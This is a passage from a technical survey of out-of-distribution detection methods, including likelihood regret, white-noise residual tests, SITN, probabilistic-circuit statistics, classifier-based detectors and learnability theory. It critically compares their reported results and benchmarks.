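Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, designed a score for variational autoencoders. The encoder reads an image x and gives the mean and spread, τ(x), of a normal distribution over codes. The decoder, with parameters θ, turns codes back into images. Training maximises a lower bound L on the log-density. At test time they keep the decoder fixed and search for the code distribution τ̂(x) that gives the highest bound for this one image. The score is the improvement:

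$$\text{LR}(x)=L\big(x;\theta,\hat\tau(x)\big)-L\big(x;\theta,\tau(x)\big).$$

The encoder has learned to find good codes for images like the training data, so these should leave little room for improvement.

For any code distribution, L equals log p_θ(x) minus the divergence of that distribution from the true distribution of codes given x. The log p_θ(x) terms cancel in this difference, so regret measures the encoder's error. If an encoder found the best code for every image, the regret would always be zero and the test would detect nothing. To compute the final difference, the published algorithm replaces L with a tighter estimate based on several samples. As the number of samples grows, both estimates approach log p_θ(x), so the measured regret shrinks towards zero.

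With an autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST, regret raised the AUC against MNIST from 0.201 to 0.988. With one trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUC against SVHN from 0.193 to 0.875. The score based on PNG file size did slightly better on SVHN, at 0.912, but reached only 0.032 on random noise, where regret reached 0.994. Xiao and colleagues write that their score is effective on all the tasks. This overstates its results on CelebA and LSUN, where its AUCs were 0.714 and 0.691, although none of the five competing scores, including the plain likelihood, did better on either.

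The method depends on limiting which parts of the model can adapt to the test image. When Xiao and colleagues let the decoder adapt as well, the AUC for SVHN fell to 0.195, presumably because a flexible decoder can learn any single image. A variant that adjusts the code distribution directly, instead of retraining the encoder, needs less computation but has been less reliable. It reached 0.967 for FashionMNIST against MNIST in the original experiments, but only 0.589 when *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) repeated the test. The encoder variant scored 0.961 in the repeat.

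### Correlation left in the residuals

Wang and colleagues subtract an autoregressive model's pixel predictions from the image and rescale the errors to unit variance. If the predictions are the true conditional averages, the errors T₁, …, T_d for in-distribution images are white noise, meaning they are uncorrelated. A model trained on other images leaves more structure in the errors. For example, the outline of a face is more visible in the errors of a model trained on CIFAR-10 than in those of one trained on CelebA.

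They measure this structure with the Box-Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series:

$$Q_{BP}=d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where ρ̂_l is the correlation between errors l places apart. Their example compares this with a test on the sequence's length. Choose a random point on a circle of radius √2 and repeat its two coordinates until the sequence is full. The mean square is exactly 1, as expected of noise, so a test on length accepts the sequence. But the correlation at a distance of two places is 1, so the Box-Pierce statistic is at least d, whereas for white noise it averages about L.

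For images, Wang and colleagues include only vertical distances, which are multiples of 96 places in a colour image 32 pixels wide. They expect the errors from foreign photographs to be correlated along the image's axes, so other distances would mostly add noise. This expectation is another assumption about Q. The table gives AUCs for errors from a deep autoregressive model and from a linear one. Fitting the linear model is equivalent to fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels.

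| Trained on | Foreign images | Deep model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The linear model reaches an AUC of 0.95 on house numbers, although its own likelihood reaches only 0.02 on the same pair of datasets. Because the model does not represent objects, Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can largely be solved by comparing textures. On CIFAR-100, where textures are similar, they did better with a linear model fitted to the reconstruction residuals of a variational autoencoder. Its AUC was 0.80 with one size of latent code and 0.84 with another.

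They then generated images that blend two ImageNet classes and used the unblended classes as the out-distribution. On this task, the plain likelihood performed much better than before, and the white-noise test no longer had a consistent advantage. They doubt that a universally effective test exists and suggest designing tests for each problem, using prior knowledge of the likely outliers.

### One image as a sample of 3,072 numbers

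A sequence of randomly chosen +1s and −1s passes the white-noise test because its entries are uncorrelated, and it passes a test on length because its mean square is 1. But it contains only two values, so it is not standard normal noise. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), Philipp Bomatter, Jack Geary and Henry Gouk check the noise vector z that a flow-matching model assigns to an image for both correlated entries and values that are not normally distributed. Under a perfect model, the entries of z for an in-distribution image are independent standard normal numbers. A single colour image therefore supplies a sample of 3,072 numbers, so the test does not need a batch.

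They check the shape of the distribution with the Anderson-Darling statistic. If z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ are the sorted entries and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

$$S_{AD}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)})+\ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

The statistic is large when the entries have the wrong mean, spread or shape.

To check independence, they compute the power spectrum of z, which gives the strength of each frequency, and divide its standard deviation by its mean. The result, S_CV, is close to 1 for white noise and larger when a few frequencies dominate. Suppose each value in z appears twice in a row. The entries still have a normal distribution, and at a false positive rate of 5% the Anderson-Darling test would accept about three in four such vectors. But S_CV is about 1.41, and its standard deviation for white noise of this length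 is about 0.026, so it easily detects the repetition.

The independence check is closely related to the white-noise test. Parseval's theorem, a standard identity for power spectra, implies that S_CV squared is the sum of the squared correlations at all distances, with the end of the vector joined to its beginning. S_CV squared is therefore a version of the Box-Pierce statistic that includes every distance. This avoids the choice of distances that Wang and colleagues made for images, but it keeps the noise that they removed.

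The final score, called SITN, ranks each statistic against held-out in-distribution images and takes the higher rank. The table compares AUCs computed with the same flow-matching models, except that WAIC uses five of them. "Density of states" refers to the kernel version.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | WAIC | Density of states | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
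| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

On damaged CIFAR-10 images, SITN averages an AUC of 0.85 over 19 kinds of damage, against 0.78 for density of states and 0.59 for the likelihood. It detects JPEG compression particularly well, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.45 for the likelihood. Its weakest results are 0.60 for reduced contrast and 0.64 for fog. The two statistics complement each other, since the Anderson-Darling statistic responds more to changes in brightness and S_CV responds more to motion blur.

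These experiments use only CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as foreign collections. They omit CIFAR-100, on which density of states and the white-noise test with deep autoregressive models both largely failed. Bomatter and colleagues also claim that SITN lacks the likelihood's bias towards simple images, because its score is not strongly related to file size within CIFAR-10. But they report false alarms on CIFAR-10 images with large areas of constant background, which the flow does not turn into normal noise and which remain visible in z. SITN therefore still misjudges at least one kind of simple image, though it does so by flagging these images too readily.

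They promise "strict control of false positive rates", which requires only held-out in-distribution images, half to build the ranks and half to set the threshold. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, their theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, a false positive rate of at most about 20%. A more direct argument gives about 8%, because the second half played no part in building the score. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 test images are close to the target. However, the same calibration works for any score, including the plain likelihood, and the guarantee does not cover how often the test detects out-of-distribution images.

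Their analysis of power considers only foreign inputs whose noise vectors z follow N(0, a²I), which differ from the usual ones only in length. For these inputs, the length of z already contains all the evidence, so the analysis does not show what the two new statistics add. (The printed density ratio also uses the length of x where it should use the length of z, and it omits a factor of one half in the exponent.)

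Neither statistic changes if we cyclically shift the entries of z. Under P, all 3,072 shifted versions are equally likely. Let Q draw z from the noise distribution, shift it so that the largest entry comes first, and decode it. SITN flags samples from Q no more often than it flags in-distribution samples, but a test for whether the largest entry comes first catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1 in 3,072. Few users would mind missing samples from this Q, because P could easily have produced each of them. The faces and low-contrast photographs that SITN often misses matter more in practice.

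### Every node of a circuit

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a test for batches that keeps many more numbers. In a probabilistic circuit, each input node gives the probability of one variable's value, product nodes multiply the results of other nodes, and sum nodes take weighted averages. The last node, the root, gives p(x). Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Narayanan C Krishnan record the likelihood at a chosen set of nodes as a vector ℓ(x). For a batch of M inputs, their statistic is

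$$\Delta=\Big\|\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(x_i)-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x)]\Big\| ,$$

where P is the circuit's own distribution. For a suitable class of circuits, they can compute this expectation and the covariance matrix Σ of ℓ(x) exactly. They flag the batch when Δ exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{M}+\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{M}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^2)}} ,$$

where α is the target false positive rate and z₁₋α is the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. The threshold needs no held-out data.

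Testing the extra nodes can detect changes that a test on p(x) misses. For the coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a circuit can model 100 flips by multiplying 100 input nodes, one for each position. Sorting the heads to the front of each sequence leaves p(x), the value at the root, unchanged. But the first position is now always heads, which raises the average at its input node from 0.625 to 0.75, and a test on that node can detect the increase if the batch is large enough.

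If the coin is flipped once and the result is copied 100 times, every sequence is all heads or all tails. Each position still shows heads 75% of the time, so every input node has the correct average. A test on the input nodes with a target of 5% would flag about 27% of large batches, because the random errors at all 100 positions are identical, and further data would not increase that share. Adding the root would make no practical difference, since its value never exceeds 3.2 × 10⁻¹³. Bhumika and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, Δ cannot separate distributions that have the same average at every chosen node. Because Δ compares only averages, it also discards some of the information in the node values it uses. Their real circuits do contain sum nodes that cover several variables, which can detect some kinds of dependence.

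The experiments tested the method on five tabular datasets, treating one class as in-distribution and each of the others as foreign. The table gives the share of batches flagged at a target of 5%, with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and typicality for comparison.

| Batch size | Foreign: circuit | Foreign: MMD | Foreign: typicality | Held-out: circuit | Held-out: MMD | Held-out: typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
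| 1 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 68.1% | 35.2% | 6.5% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 60.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 85.1% | 17.8% | 80.7% | 75.3% |

The test is useless for single rows but strong for batches of 100. But the comparison favours it, because the other tests had to use samples from the circuit as their reference. With real held-out rows, which most users could set aside, those tests would probably raise fewer false alarms. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 36.9% at batch size 10 for what appears to be the same setting, and the paper does not explain the difference from 71.6%.

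That second table also shows that more statistics can make a test weaker. With input and sum nodes, the vector has 118 entries and the test detects 36.9% of foreign batches of 10. Adding the product nodes lengthens the vector to 261 entries and lowers the detection rate to 17.7%.

Using the circuit as the only reference causes false alarms on images. For handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, the test flagged 17.8% of batches of 1,000 in-distribution digits. At the full 28 by 28 pixels, it flagged 82.3%. Small errors in the circuit accumulate over many nodes, and a large batch makes them detectable. The test correctly detects that the digits differ from the circuit's distribution, but the user wanted to know whether they differ from the training data.

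## Do detectors that use no density escape the problem?

The statistics considered so far all come from a density model. A more popular family of detectors instead uses the classifier that the detector is meant to protect. A classifier reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities. One common detector flags an image when its largest class probability is low. Others use the largest logit, or the distance between the image's features and those of the training images.

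Each of these scores is still a number computed from the input, so the impossibility proof by Zhang and colleagues applies whenever different inputs get the same score. This can easily happen with class probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 7 give probabilities of 95% and 5%, and so do logits of 3 and 0. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) states this as a proposition about detectors built on vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. An image that matches every name poorly gets the same score as one that matches every name well, if the differences between the matches are the same for both images.

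Zhang and colleagues also object that if P never produces an input x, the class probabilities given x have no true value, so a classifier has to extrapolate. Detectors are needed because such extrapolation is unreliable.

### Two different questions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues, makes the broadest case against detectors that use no density. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Logit-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the score can fix this.

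The gap exists even for a perfect classifier. Let P be an equal mixture of two normal distributions in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with variance 1 in each coordinate, and let these be the two classes. The probability that a point belongs to the right-hand class is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4x_1}} ,$$

which does not involve x₂. The classifier is therefore 99.97% sure about the point (2, 100), although P practically never produces such a point. If we set the test to a false positive rate of 5%, it flags the strip where x₁ is within about 0.42 of zero. Points in that strip are ambiguous between the classes, but P does produce them. A network trained on this task also has no reason to keep x₂ among its features, and if it drops x₂, a distance between features will miss (2, 100) as well.

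Li and colleagues found the same failure in image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the out-distribution. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy, but the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, since nothing in the task required it to tell them apart. They scored the images by Mahalanobis distance, which is

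$$\min_c\;(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c),$$

where e(x) is the feature vector, μ_c the average feature vector of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features within classes. The AUC was 0.537.

Mahalanobis distance implicitly uses a density. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance Σ, the squared distance to the nearest class mean is, up to a constant, −2 times the log-density under that class. Thresholding the distance is therefore a likelihood-based test in feature space, and the distance's level sets consist of pieces of ellipsoids.

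### How much do the features contain?

To find out how far better scores could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate in-distribution features from OOD features. Unlike a real detector, it learned from examples of the same OOD sets it would be tested on. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets were textures, iNaturalist photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside the usual thousand. On held-out examples, the classifier could not completely separate the harder sets from the in-distribution data. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, a much larger network, its AUC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95.

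They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because another method might do better than a linear classifier on the same features. In the earlier example, a standard normal distribution in the plane is folded into the top-right and bottom-left quadrants. The original and folded distributions are both symmetric about the origin, so every linear score has an AUC of 0.5, while the best test reaches 0.75. Linear classifiers usually do well on the features of large networks, so the oracle is a reasonable guide, but a better method might remove some of the remaining error.

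Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 512 independent features with variance 1, and OOD inputs differ from in-distribution inputs only by a shift of 3 in one feature. A test on that feature alone has an AUC of 0.97. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all 512 features, and random variation in the other 511 reduces the AUC to about 0.58.

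Li and colleagues measured this effect by reducing the features to their main directions of variation, computed from in-distribution and OOD images together. They kept the number of directions that gave the best AUC. Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped against one out-distribution did not carry over to others. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably harder to detect. Choosing features is therefore another way of guessing Q, like choosing a background density for a likelihood ratio.

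### Uncertain about the label

Scores based on class probabilities wrongly reject some in-distribution images and accept some out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUC was around 0.6. They also found that networks were as confident about images from the "striped" class of a texture collection as about ImageNet photographs, and every logit-based score Li and colleagues tried was close to chance at separating the two.

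Across 14 networks and three out-distributions, the test based on the largest class probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a false positive rate of 5%. Scale helped, but the largest DINOv2 model, scored by its largest logit, still missed 45% of ImageNet-OOD images and 34% of texture images.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs based on image captions, the four logit-based scores missed 95% to 96% of OOD inputs, no better than random flagging. These misses matter less than the figures suggest, because the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three labels, and a user might not want them flagged if the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues argue that many applications need a model that can handle changed inputs more than one that rejects them.

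The usual remedies did not remove these errors:

- Combining Mahalanobis distance with class probabilities helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. Where the features of P and Q coincide, both scores fail together, because the network computes the logits from the features.
- Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters worked less well as training data increased. With unlimited data that uncertainty vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist.
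- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs like the examples used to train it. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
- Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but not of MNIST digits, and it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

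These experiments justify a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the whole approach is flawed. A classifier's scores aren't guaranteed to detect samples from an unspecified Q, but they can detect samples from a particular Q, and often do when the network has learned features that happen to distinguish it.

### A better fit and a worse detector

Li and colleagues do not recommend a return to generative models. Mahalanobis distance is based on the same normal distributions that detected out-of-distribution images better when they fitted ImageNet features worse. The RealNVP flows trained on faces detected CIFAR-10 images poorly when their likelihoods were lowest, but beyond a certain point further gains in likelihood lowered the AUC.

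They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a far more capable image generator trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The score was the diffusion loss, which measures how well the model removes added noise. This score detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately although it had never trained on them, so the loss did not reliably distinguish them from the training data. Flows behave similarly when they predict pixels well in images of any subject.

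Their one-dimensional example, with P = N(0,1), Q = N(2,1) and the model N(μ,1), can also show what a misfitted model gives up. The test ranks inputs by their distance from μ. Let Φ again be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For independent x from P and y from Q, the variables y − x and y + x are independent, which gives

$$\text{AUC}=ab+(1-a)(1-b),\qquad a=\Phi(\sqrt2),\quad b=\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,(1-\mu)\big).$$

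Moving μ to the left raises both b and the AUC. The last column of the table adds an out-distribution on the other side, N(−2,1).

| Model centre μ | Divergence from P, in nats | AUC against N(2,1) | AUC against N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |
| towards −∞ | towards ∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The wrong model gains at most 0.066 on one out-distribution and can lose nearly all its detection performance on the other. When a detector must guard against both, the true model has the best worst case in this family. Whether fitting P more accurately improves detection therefore depends on which out-distributions the detector must catch.

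### When can a detector be learned?

All of these detectors might simply be badly designed. Learning theory addresses that possibility by asking whether any algorithm could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a set of possible pairs D = (P, Q). A learner receives n samples S from P, never sees Q, and returns a rule A(S) that flags or accepts inputs. If a share π of the test inputs is foreign, and we ignore errors about class labels, the risk R_D of a rule is 1 − π times its false positive rate plus π times the share of OOD inputs it misses. Detection is learnable if some learner satisfies

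$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big]-\inf_h R_D(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon(n),\qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0,$$

for every pair in the set, where h ranges over the rules available to the learner. They give a parallel definition for AUC.

If the set contains all pairs, detection is not learnable whenever two available rules disagree about which inputs to flag. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a learner trained on P = N(0,1) has the same data whether Q is N(4,1) or N(0, 0.1²). It should accept inputs near zero in the first case and flag them in the second, but it cannot determine which case it is in, however much data from P it has.

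Disjoint supports remove that conflict, but they are not enough either. Fang and colleagues proved this for sets of rules with limited flexibility, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to learners that may return any rule. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1. After finitely many samples, the learner must accept most of the interval to avoid raising too many false alarms. But the same samples could have come from a P that produces only points from a huge finite list, with Q producing points from a different list in the same interval. The learner would then accept most of Q. If half the test inputs are foreign, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below 25% for every pair with disjoint supports.

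Garov and Chaudhuri also relax the definition from uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every pair in the set, to non-uniform learnability, where the number of samples needed can depend on the pair. The learner still stops with a guaranteed error. The table gives their results for disjoint supports with further assumptions.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
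| None | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the support of P has a known maximum diameter |
| Density of P or of Q is Hölder continuous, with known constants | Yes | If the support of P has a known maximum diameter |
| Support of P is convex, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Support of P is convex, and P has a density | Yes | No, even with a maximum diameter |

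When the supports of P and Q are more than τ apart, the learner is a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts every point within τ of a training sample. None of those points can come from Q, and with enough samples the accepted region provably covers nearly all of P.

Hölder continuity limits how fast a density can change by requiring |f(x) − f(y)| to be at most C times a fixed power of the distance between x and y. If the density of P has this property, it cannot drop suddenly from a high value to zero. When the supports of P and Q are disjoint, the support of Q must therefore lie some distance from the regions where P is dense. The learner estimates the density of P and accepts the regions where it is high enough. This is the original likelihood-based test, and it provably works here if the density estimate is accurate.

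If the support of P is convex, it contains every point between training samples, so the learner accepts the samples' convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. This fails if P puts 99% of its mass on the edge of a disc, because the hull of any finite sample leaves out almost all of the edge. Requiring P to have a density rules this out, because the boundary of a convex region then has probability zero. A thin dense ring near the edge can still make the necessary sample size arbitrarily large, so the result is only non-uniform.

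The guarantees are still impractical for images. If P filled a ball of radius 2τ in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, covering it would take at least 2³⁰⁷² samples. Photographs occupy far less of the space, but nobody knows τ, and the guarantees no longer apply if the assumed value is too large. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have favourable properties and because no adversary picks the pairs used in benchmarks.

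The level-set argument leaves open whether a detector could succeed by using the whole input, because Zhang's proposition concerns one fixed statistic at a time. The learnability theorems apply to every rule computed from the input, so choosing a better statistic does not avoid them. They also show that detection requires a restriction on the pairs (P, Q). In one setting, with bounded inputs and finitely many possible in-distributions, Fang and colleagues show that a restriction suffices exactly when, for each P, a single rule is nearly the best available both on P and on every permitted Q. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

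### The benchmark can pick the winner

A benchmark also restricts Q, usually to a handful of image collections. The table shows how much AUC depends on that choice for two detectors, using results reported in *RankOOD* (2025) with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset. One detector uses the largest class probability, and the other combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network.

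| Foreign images | Largest class probability | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Textures | 0.773 | 0.698 |
| SVHN | 0.784 | 0.538 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.821 | 0.488 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.785 | 0.439 |

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared three well-known detectors on 16 pairs of datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, would look excellent on a benchmark of handwritten digits but worse than useless on one built on CIFAR-10.

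The choice of in-distribution dataset matters as much. De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on 17 in-distribution datasets, and at a false positive rate of 5%, each detector missed more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset. With a dataset of bird species as the in-distribution, scoring images by their largest softmax probability gave a miss rate of 23%, compared with 2% for the largest logit. The gap arose because the birds differed from OOD images mainly in how strongly they matched any class name, and softmax discards that information. On ImageNet, the softmax score did better than the logit. Another detector, which compares images with a long list of additional words, had a miss rate 13.1 percentage points lower than that of the softmax score on ImageNet, but 38.4 points higher on MNIST.

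The ranking of detectors can change with the training recipe, even when the training data and architecture are fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best on every network, and recipes that raised classification accuracy above the standard network's tended to make detection slightly worse.

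A reader can therefore learn little about a detector from an AUC of 0.95 without knowing the in-distribution P, the family of out-distributions, and whether the figure is an average over that family or its worst case. If the family is a list of datasets, the claim covers only those datasets. The family can also be defined by a condition, such as every out-distribution Q whose features stay at least τ away from those of P, and users can compare that condition with the inputs they expect.

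Stating the family also determines how much detail the detector should use. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and half are cats, a model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed, so dogs seem more anomalous than cats. Someone who wants to detect other species should ignore breeds, but a breeder looking for unfamiliar dogs needs to tell them apart.
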